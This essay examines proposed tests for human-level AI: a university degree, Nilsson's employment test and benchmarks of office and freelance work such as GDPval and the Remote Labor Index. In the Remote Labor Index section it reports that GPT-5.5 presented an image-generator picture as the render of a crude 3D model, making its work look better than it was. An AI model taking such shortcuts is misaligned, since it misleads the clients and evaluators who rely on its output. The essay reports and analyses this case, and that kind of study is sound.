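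A degree also takes much longer than a single exam, which makes rare mistakes easier to find. Davis warns that a program may make an occasional grotesque error that never appears in controlled testing. A program that makes such an error on one question in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through a 100-question exam without one (0.999¹⁰⁰), but only about a 2% chance of getting through 40 such exams. However, an examiner would take off only the marks for that question, no matter how bizarre the answer. Davis also points out that exams rarely reward a candidate for admitting ignorance instead of guessing.

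The best argument for the university test is that a degree requires a student to learn unfamiliar material for years, which is close to the definition of general intelligence. This is true of nearly all human students but doubtful for a language model. The standard undergraduate curriculum is among the best-documented bodies of knowledge in the world, and the model has probably read most of it before enrolling, so it could graduate without learning anything at university.

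Teachers have a simple way to check. They give the same kind of test at the start and end of a course and calculate the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

g = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5. The physicist Richard Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, found average gains of 0.23 in traditional introductory physics courses and 0.48 in courses with more active teaching. A machine that scores 90% on the first day and 92% on the last has a gain of 0.2. The student would have given better evidence of being able to learn than the machine, despite getting a lower grade.

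An initial score of 90% also leaves little room for improvement, so the organisers would do better to include courses on material the machine can't have seen. Translation tests provide some evidence of how a machine would do on such courses. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, after giving them a grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all of these materials in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them.

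That looks very much like passing a course from the set reading. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples and very little from the explanations of grammar. A student who ignored the explanations would struggle in a subject that depended on them.

Gemini also had access to the whole book while it translated. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless it saves notes and rereads them later. Allowing notes is fair, since human students rely on them heavily. Unlike a semester's homework, a four-year test would measure whether a machine can build on its first-year notes in a third-year course and find the right page among thousands.

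The length of a degree is also a practical problem. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 in less time than an undergraduate needs to finish one. If developers may swap in a newer model every year, the machine that graduates will not be the one that enrolled, and much of its improvement will have come from the company's training runs. A strict organiser would freeze the model on the first day and let it keep only what it had stored for itself. The model would then be badly out of date by graduation, so developers are unlikely to want this.

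### The parts of the test so far

The table lists the closest known result for each part of the test. Different systems achieved these results, often with different kinds of human help.

| Part of the test | Closest result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | o1's reported score on Tokyo's entrance papers; Flynn's portfolio and interview | Largely, though o1 never applied and Flynn was a special case |
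| Attendance "in the same way as humans" | BINA48, by Skype for 16 weeks | Only in a loose sense |
| Coursework | ChatGPT's B in a control systems course | Yes for most written work in that course, with people handing it in |
| Exams | GPT-4's answers in psychology at Reading | Yes for unsupervised written exams |
| Group work | BINA48's presentation with a partner | Barely tested |
| Laboratory work | None among these cases | No |
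| Years of continuity | Xueba 01's four-year programme, begun in 2025 | Not yet known |
| The degree | None known | No |

One machine would have to do all of this, and a small failure rate adds up over 40 courses. A machine with a 98% chance of passing each course would pass them all only 45% of the time, if its failures were independent. Universities let people retake courses, and one retake per course would raise this to 98%. More likely, though, the failures would all be of the same kind. A system without hands, for example, would fail the chemistry practical however often it retook it.

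A machine could avoid laboratory work by taking an online degree in a subject such as history or computer science. Current models are probably close to being able to do the written work for one. The main obstacles are partly administrative, since universities check identity, supervise exams by webcam and forbid students from handing in a machine's work. A university that wanted to run the test could waive those rules for one openly declared agent, give its work to markers who didn't know whose it was, and check whether it was still enrolled four years later.

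## The employment test: how to count the jobs a machine can do

Nilsson's employment test covers every job that people are paid to do, while a degree prepares a student for only a few lines of work. Its score is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it can show progress long before any machine passes. But the same machines could score 32% or less than 10% on Nilsson's own sample of jobs, depending on how one counts.

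### What Nilsson asked for

Nilsson's 2005 article included 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, an online employment service. According to his lecture slides, the full list had more than 1,500. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Nilsson explains that he meant every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management.

He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. His reply, which the Foresight Institute reprints, was to ask what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." This is a good answer to a researcher who claims to be aiming at human-level AI, but it is slightly unfair because no single human does all of them. Hardly anyone could work as a geographer, an engine repairer and a marriage counsellor, so almost everyone would fail if they had to do every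 job on the list.

Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Later in the article, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he said the test could instead count the jobs we are able to automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

The change makes sense, because employment depends on much more than what machines can do. A restaurant may keep its dishwasher because he costs less than a robot. The whip-makers lost their jobs because people bought cars, not because machines could make whips. Davis similarly argues that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. The drawback is that somebody would have to test the machines to measure capability, whereas governments already publish employment figures.

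The score also depends on whether the list of jobs stays fixed. Suppose there are 100 jobs, machines take over 60 of them, and people find 40 new ones that machines can't do. The score is 60% on the original list, but zero out of 80 on a list of the jobs people now hold. Counting only current human jobs could keep the score near zero forever, because every success removes a job from the list. A fixed list avoids this, though after a few decades it would include many jobs that no longer need doing.

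### One machine that can be taught

The fraction can count the jobs done by all machines together or by a single machine. If engineers built ten programs, each for a different job in Nilsson's sample, the programs together would score 10 out of 22, or 45%, but each alone would score 1 out of 22, or less than 5%. Nilsson's definition fits the combined count, since he wrote only that "machines" should perform the jobs, but he aimed his research programme at the single-machine count.

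In the abstract that Adams and colleagues reprint, Nilsson proposes that his "educable" system start with "minimal, although extensive" built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. The idea goes back to Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Nilsson also draws on Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who argued in 1961 that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems so it can use methods from the easier ones to solve the harder ones.

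For the child's starting abilities, Nilsson cites a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. Nilsson thought these might be necessary steps to human-level AI. Progress since then has been very uneven. Language models can write a passable psychology exam, but robots still struggle to fold a shirt.

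Employers and research sponsors have little reason to prefer the educable system. Nilsson recalls that when he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors asked exactly what the robot would do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. A company that needs parcels packed will likewise tend to buy whatever packs them most cheaply. The score could therefore rise for years without anyone building the educable system Nilsson wanted.

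A challenge he had set in 1996 is much better on this point. He asked for a robot to do odd jobs and run errands in an ordinary office building that nobody had adapted for robots. The people in the building would know nothing about the robot except what it could sense and how it could move, and could give it any task they might reasonably expect of it. They could instruct and train it, but nobody could program it after it left the factory, and it had to work for a year without going back. Nilsson didn't think the builders could anticipate every task, so the robot would have to learn some of them on the job.

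The same rule would improve the employment test. The organisers could choose the jobs after the developers hand over the machine, and then give it the training a new employee would receive. This would also partly answer the complaint that no human could pass. Few people can do even five of Nilsson's 22 jobs now, but most adults could learn to do several.

### Jobs, tasks and the word "acceptably"

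Most ways of scoring the test fit one formula:

score = Σ(wⱼ × aⱼ) / Σwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of job j and aⱼ is the fraction of it that machines can do. aⱼ is 0 or 1 if only whole jobs count, but can be any value from 0 to 1 if individual tasks count.

An employment test's score can depend heavily on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 split an advertised public-sector job into six tasks and estimated how much of each current AI could do. It gave 0.6 for regular reports on staffing matters, 0.5 for building automated tools, 0.3 for finding out what users needed, and 0.2 for each of three tasks that mostly involved dealing with people. The average is 0.33, so this job adds a third of a job to the score if we count tasks, but nothing if we count whole jobs.

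Some researchers instead treat an occupation as replaceable once computers can do more than a certain percentage of its tasks. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The advertised job would count as automated with a cut-off of 30% but not 40%.

Counting whole jobs is closer to what Nilsson wrote, and it accounts for some tasks being indispensable. A machine that watches the cameras and writes the reports may do 90% of a security guard's work, but the employer still needs a guard if the other 10% is dealing with intruders. However, a whole-job score might stay at zero through many years of real progress, so it would be sensible to report the share of tasks as well.

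The weighting of tasks within a job seems to matter much less. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats an analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who rated how suitable 18,939 job tasks were for machine learning and averaged the ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. Importance ratings existed for only 659 of the 923 occupations. In the repeat analysis, leaving out the weights made almost no difference, and the weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.986. But these are ratings of how suitable the tasks look, not measurements of machines doing them, and an average can still hide a low rating for an essential task.

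Nilsson didn't define "acceptably". *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) counts output as acceptable if a supervisor, client or regulator would consider it satisfactory, even if it isn't perfect. A person may check it briefly, as a supervisor would check anyone's work, but if somebody has to revise it substantially, the machine hasn't done the task. Each part of the work is weighted by the time it takes. If a paralegal spends six hours a day on documents and two with clients, a machine that can handle only the documents scores 75%.

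A machine that does a task satisfactorily once may still make too many errors over a year. An employer might accept a hand packer who damages one parcel in 1,000. But a home health aide who gives a patient three doses of medicine a day, and gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, will make a mistake with that patient about once a year. Each job needs its own limit on errors, and the severity of the worst errors probably matters more than the total number of errors.

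Some couples would refuse to see a machine counsellor no matter how good its advice was. The organisers should ignore these refusals and judge only the advice if the test is about capability, but the refusals matter if it is about replacing the counsellor.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* raises the further problem that every job includes work people tend not to notice. An advert for a receptionist is unlikely to mention calming down an angry visitor or realising that a colleague has gone missing. Scoring a machine against written job descriptions leaves out this work and makes the score too high. It would be better to have the machine do the job for a few months and then ask its colleagues what went wrong. The paper also criticises Nilsson for leaving out unpaid work. Looking after one's own children or making coffee in one's own kitchen doesn't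 count towards the employment test, although a cleaner who does the same things for money is on his list.

### Counting the 22 jobs

The table is a rough sorting of Nilsson's sample, made up for this example. Nilsson didn't sort the jobs himself, and some could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Kind of work | Jobs in Nilsson's sample | Share of the 22 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at a desk | Meeting and convention planner, financial examiner, computer programmer, procurement and sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer | 7 (32%) |
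| Mostly being present with people or at a place | Receptionist, library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide, security guard, retail salesperson, marriage and family counsellor | 7 (32%) |
| Mostly manual | Maid and housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm and nursery worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler, hand packer | 8 (36%) |

If machines could do all the desk jobs and none of the others, they would score 32% with every title counted equally. Counsellors can see couples by video, so someone might move that job to the first row, which would raise the score to 36%. Planners may have to be at the convention, so that job might move out of the first row, which would lower the score.

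Counting workers instead of occupations lowers the machines' score from 32% to below 10%. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the country has well over three million retail salespeople and well over three million home health and personal care aides, whom the bureau counts together. Security guards, receptionists and maids add about three million more. The seven desk occupations together employ fewer than a million people, so they make up less than a tenth of the total even before we add the other ten occupations.

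Counting wages would give a score in between, since desk jobs tend to pay more. If desk jobs paid twice as much as other jobs on average, the machines could score up to about 18%.

The best weighting depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much AI could affect the labour market should count workers or wages. If the aim is to measure general intelligence, there is a case for counting titles, because three million salespeople do broadly similar work and a machine that learned to do it would have shown its ability at only one job. However, the number of titles depends on how the list's compilers divided up the work. If they had split computer programmers into five specialities, the desk jobs would have made up 11 of 26 titles, or 42%, without any machine becoming more capable.

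A sample of 22 is also small. Nilsson didn't say how he chose the jobs, but even if he had drawn them at random and machines could do 11 of them, the true share of the full list could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

### Later versions

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition resembles the employment test, but it sets a higher standard than "acceptably" and suggests weighting jobs by their economic value. It doesn't include a list of jobs or a way to test systems on them.

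Years before the charter, MIRI suggested both as a way to develop Nilsson's test. Its explainer describes a standard list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass every exam. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they spent a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train much faster.

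Exams would be cheaper than a year's employment, but they would share the weakness that Davis finds in other exams written for people. Such exams don't test abilities that almost everyone has but a machine may lack. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't need to check whether the candidate can tell a plastic bag from a dog.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* took a related approach, using experts' opinions instead of exams. The experts rated how well AI could do 13 occupational tasks that required different mixes of reasoning, language, perception and movement, partly to find out what made such ratings difficult. In September 2022 the project repeated the exercise and had the experts rate the separate capabilities each task required, hoping this would help them look beyond the particular workplace. No machine attempted the tasks, so the accuracy of the ratings was limited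 by the experts' knowledge of AI.

In 2023 the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis proposed a "replacement test", which a system passes if it can successfully take over a task from another system, such as a person, in a given setting. The test judges one task in one setting instead of measuring the fraction of jobs a machine can do. A machine might replace a night guard in an empty warehouse but not in a hospital.

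The newest of these proposals is the "Turing-AGI Test", which the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggests in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. Ng (2026) complains that companies claim to be close to AGI by using too low a standard. In his test, a judge designs several days of remote work that the developers don't know about beforehand. The machine gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. It might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, getting feedback as it works. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

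Ng's test restores much of what Nilsson wanted and the fraction leaves out, because one machine has to learn work that its developers didn't prepare it for. Its main drawback is that it covers only remote work, which excludes at least the eight manual jobs in Nilsson's sample. Ng also doesn't fix the number of jobs. Success at call-centre work chosen by one judge would be little evidence that the machine could do bookkeeping, so the organisers would need several judges and a good many jobs, much as the coffee test needs many homes. The test also lasts only a few days, far less than the year that Nilsson's office robot had to last.

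### Every task or every occupation

Small changes in wording can also move experts' forecasts by decades. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will overtake people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. Most of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply.

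The paper calls the two questions logically similar. Machines should reach the occupations milestone first or at the same time, because an occupation is made up of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others. Machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation. Yet the researchers' forecasts put the occupations milestone much later. The table gives the years by which their combined answers put the chance of reaching each milestone at 50%.

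| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite.

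*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the first survey, in which both questions were about what machines could do. Some respondents may still have been thinking of adoption, which is an easy mistake to make, and Nilsson's own first wording makes it easier. Or "every task" may make respondents think of the problems AI researchers work on, while "any occupation" makes them think of surgeons and priests. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and framing may contribute.

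The gap has nearly halved since 2022, almost entirely because the occupations date moved by 66 years while the tasks date moved by 17. A forecast that moves 66 years in two surveys is a poor guide to when machines will pass the employment test. The tasks date has been steadier, but that alone is not a good reason to accept it as the answer.

A third wording avoids the extremes of "every" and "any". *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff at Anthropic, which published the survey, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of it, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, but their work is also unusually computer-based, so both groups could be right about their own jobs. Even if AI could do 80% of everybody's work by 2030,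 Nilsson's score for whole jobs might still be zero, because the remaining fifth could include something that each employer needs a person to do.

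## How much paid work AI systems can do now

Nobody has run the employment test by putting machines in each job on a list long enough to see whether an employer would be satisfied. Researchers have instead measured smaller pieces of work. In the best results, experts judged an AI system's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons on well-defined office tasks, but in only 16% of whole freelance projects. Neither figure covers physical work, which is the main work of nearly half the people in Nilsson's sample of occupations.

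### Office tasks judged against professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers the widest range of occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they picked the mostly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. None of Nilsson's 22 job titles is on the list, but it includes software developers, editors and lawyers, whose work is fairly close to that of his computer programmer, proofreader and paralegal.

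Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with files attached, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to use a price list to prepare a quote for a customer. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

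For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because Grok's responses sometimes included its name. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so each score depends partly on the graders' personal preferences.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since then, so the best systems would probably score higher by December 2026.

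Nilsson required only that machines do the work acceptably, which is a lower standard than matching an expert. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate a sample of the losing work, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the others were "acceptable but subpar". This implies that at most 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29), even though the professional's version was usually better.

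About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. These mistakes occurred in nearly 2% of all GPT-5's work. At that rate, an employee who did one of these tasks each workday would make a catastrophic mistake about every eleven weeks, which few employers would accept.

Checking for such mistakes also limits how much time the models save. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check the result, and would have to redo the task if it wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that trying GPT-5 once and redoing its failures would make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With the same checking time and a 74% success rate, the expert would still be less than twice as fast.

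GDPval's tasks are also easier than the same work would be in an office. Each request contains nearly all the context, and nobody has to consult a colleague, use the company's own software or handle confidential personal data. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files.

### Whole freelance projects

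The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on complete commissioned projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought examples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, including product animations, floor plans, video advertisements, music arrangements and data analysis. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

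An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In the first round, in October 2025, the agent Manus scored highest, at 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its score by value was only 1.2%. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

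The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore good evidence that most of the work was plainly unacceptable, but not that the evaluators passed the same projects.

About eight months later, the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this result, along with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 slightly higher, at 16.1%. The public ranking, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists no newer model. With 240 projects, sampling error alone means that Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

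Some of the increase came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By the time Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. But Opus 4.8 had these advantages too and scored only about half as much as Fable 5. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the model itself, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget.

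Even the best submissions can look better than they are. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude and untextured. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

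### A simulated office

Freelancers can often work alone, but most employees have to work with colleagues and their company's software. To test this, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a small imaginary software company in *TheAgentCompany*. The agent browses internal websites, writes and runs code, and messages co-workers played by language models. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same company, the agent has to use separate programs for managing projects, storing code, chatting and sharing files. An agent that finishes part of a task earns partial credit.

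The best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself. Xu and colleagues found that it could do a good portion of the simpler tasks but not the longer, harder ones. Companies have since replaced the models tested several times, so the figure probably understates what agents could do in late 2026. But the simulated colleagues are probably more patient and easier to reach than real ones.

APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also review, tests AI agents on work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each of its 480 tasks comes with a folder that includes documents about other clients and projects, so the agent has to work out which documents are relevant. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

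| Benchmark | Work tested | Early best score | Latest best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Separate office tasks with the context supplied | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professional tasks among irrelevant files | 30% (February 2026) | No later score |
| TheAgentCompany | Tasks in a simulated software company | 30% | No later score |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

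### Why separate tasks score so much higher

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects at a medium setting. More reasoning would have helped on the RLI, but probably not nearly enough to close the gap, so the difference between the two tests' results isn't mainly due to which model was tested.

One explanation is that every part of a project has to be good enough. If an agent had a 74% chance of succeeding at each of a project's six tasks, independently of the others, it would complete the project 16% of the time (0.74⁶), which happens to be close to Fable 5's score. The parts also have to fit together, and in about 15% of the early submissions they didn't. In one case, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

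But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken freelancers longer. If the number of parts were the whole explanation, those rates should have been lower. GPT-5 and the other models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, so length seems to matter for documents and spreadsheets but is a poor guide to difficulty across all the work in the RLI. Current models can finish coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

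The kind of work probably explains more of the gap. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office file, which language models handle well, while most RLI projects end in something the client will look at or listen to. To check an animation, an agent has to play it, notice any movement that looks wrong and find the cause in unfamiliar software. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work. The few early successes were mostly in areas such as sound effects, logos, reports and code for interactive charts.

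Both benchmarks supply the information the agent needs, so vague requests don't explain the difference. But they are part of the reason that even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't mean a system could do a whole job. An employee often has to find out what the boss wants, and may learn halfway through a task that the boss wants something different. Brand and Burnham expect that systems with very high scores would take over carrying out tasks in these occupations, while people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

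The choice of tasks also affects the scores a good deal. Surge AI had professionals write 100 tasks that involve reading documents such as loan agreements and wiring diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the GDPval results above, scored 30.7%. Surge AI sells difficult data to AI developers, so it has a reason to publish difficult tasks, but claims handlers and lawyers do have to read documents like these.

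### The computer programmer

Computer programmers write and test code, find and fix errors, change existing programs and explain to others how their programs work. They also have to ask the people who commissioned a program what it should do, and object if the answer makes no sense.

AI systems now do much of the first group of duties. According to Brand and Burnham, coding agents had already shifted software engineers from writing code to assigning it by early 2026. In the RLI, even the agents of 2025 produced some interactive charts that matched a professional's. They also made web games that worked but had graphics below a professional standard, so working code didn't guarantee that the client would accept the product.

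The evidence is weaker for the programmer's other duties. The RLI leaves out back-end development, which means writing the code that runs on a company's servers, because evaluators can't easily judge it by looking at the result. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. TheAgentCompany includes work with colleagues, but its best published score is only 30%, and the models tested were older.

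A person still usually decides what to build, chooses between conflicting requests and approves the program before customers rely on it. A machine might be able to do these things, but nobody has published a trial in which an agent held a programmer's post for several months, took requests from ordinary colleagues and kept the software running. It is fair to say that machines can do most of a programmer's coding, but without such a trial there isn't enough evidence to say that they can do the whole job.

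### The paralegal

A paralegal researches the law, drafts documents, organises evidence, interviews clients and witnesses, and makes sure papers reach the court on time. The job is a good candidate for automation because it is mostly reading and writing. A lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's work, so a machine wouldn't fail Nilsson's test just because someone checked its writing.

Language models can summarise a contract or draft a letter. GDPval includes tasks written by lawyers, and one experienced lawyer who worked on it thought these tasks had the ambiguous facts and mix of legal and business aims found in real practice. APEX-Agents is closer to the job because the agent also has to search through the files. In one task, it has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach is personal data under European law, and the folder also contains another client's papers. A score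 of 30% on such tasks would be poor for a paralegal, but the task-writers used language models to make them harder, so they may be more difficult than a typical day's work.

The best-known failure is inventing sources. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since caught many other people doing the same. If a lawyer has to look up every citation, the AI system has saved some work, but it has not done the research acceptably.

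The rest of the job is largely untested. GDPval leaves out communication between people, confidential personal data and specialised company software, all of which a paralegal at a busy firm routinely deals with. A model can write a good list of questions for a witness, but it is much less clear whether it could notice that she was frightened, gain her trust and get her to mention the letter she had left at home.

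### Jobs that need a capable robot

Eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mostly manual, by the rough sorting in the last section. US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates from 2023 and 2024 give a better idea of how many people do this work.

| Kind of work | Job titles | Approximate number of US workers | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at a desk | 7 | 0.7 million | 5% |
| Mostly being present with people or at a place | 7 | 6.2 million | 48% |
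| Mostly manual | 8 | 6.1 million | 47% |

Home health and personal care aides make up well over half of the manual group, with nearly four million workers. Most of the others are maids and housekeeping cleaners, hand packers and dishwashers. The true share is somewhat higher, because the Bureau's survey leaves out self-employed people and most workers on farms.

About 36% of the job titles, covering about 47% of the workers, are mostly out of reach for AI systems because they lack capable robots. Robots already do some of the work of hand packers and machine assemblers, in warehouses and factories that companies have arranged for them. Excluding these two jobs would lower both figures, with the share of workers falling to about 42%.

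The case for raising the figures is stronger. Retail salespeople stock shelves and fetch shoes from the stockroom, security guards patrol, and library assistants put books back. A chatbot can't do these things, even if it answers every customer's question correctly. If these duties are essential, the robot problem affects half the job titles and about 85% of the workers.

Physical care, the largest manual occupation, may be among the last that robots can do. OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, a majority of its 12 experts thought that AI could fully carry out four of the 13 occupational tasks and could not yet carry out five. They disagreed about the other four. They generally rated AI lower on physical tasks than on reasoning and language, and both the robotics experts and the others were sceptical about moving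 and handling people's bodies. Their opinions on language are now badly out of date. Their opinions on physical care are much less so, since the best reported robot still fails at nearly half its household chores in unfamiliar homes, and mistakes are much more serious when handling a patient.

### Capability and use

Figures on adoption and employment don't measure capability directly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In autumn 2023, under 4% said they had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and two years later about 10% said so. When the Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, the figure jumped to somewhat under a fifth.

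That jump came mostly from the new wording, so it doesn't mean firms found far more work for AI. A firm also counts as a user whether AI does half its work or drafts one email. And many firms have work AI could do but don't use it, because they haven't tried it, don't trust it with their data or can't spare anybody to set it up.

Demand for freelance work changes faster, since a client who no longer needs a translator can just not post the job. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), Upwork's managers acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. The data company Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 categories, including a 32% fall in writing and a 20% fall in translation.

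These falls are larger than Fable 5's 15.8% on the RLI, and many came before Fable 5 existed, but fewer advertisements don't show that machines did the work acceptably. Clients may be settling for lower quality than the RLI's evaluators would accept, or doing the work themselves with a chatbot's help. Some may also have moved to another platform or had less to spend. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours, though both companies would benefit if the public believed this.

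Beginners have lost the most work. According to Huxiu, the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found a similar pattern among employees. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

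Other economists dispute the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All three would hurt young programmers around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the economy was not changing unusually fast. The Stanford economists replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computer jobs. Their evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of beginners, but it can't show how much of a beginner's job AI can do. An employer might cut junior posts because senior staff with AI now do more work, or because it expects AI to improve.

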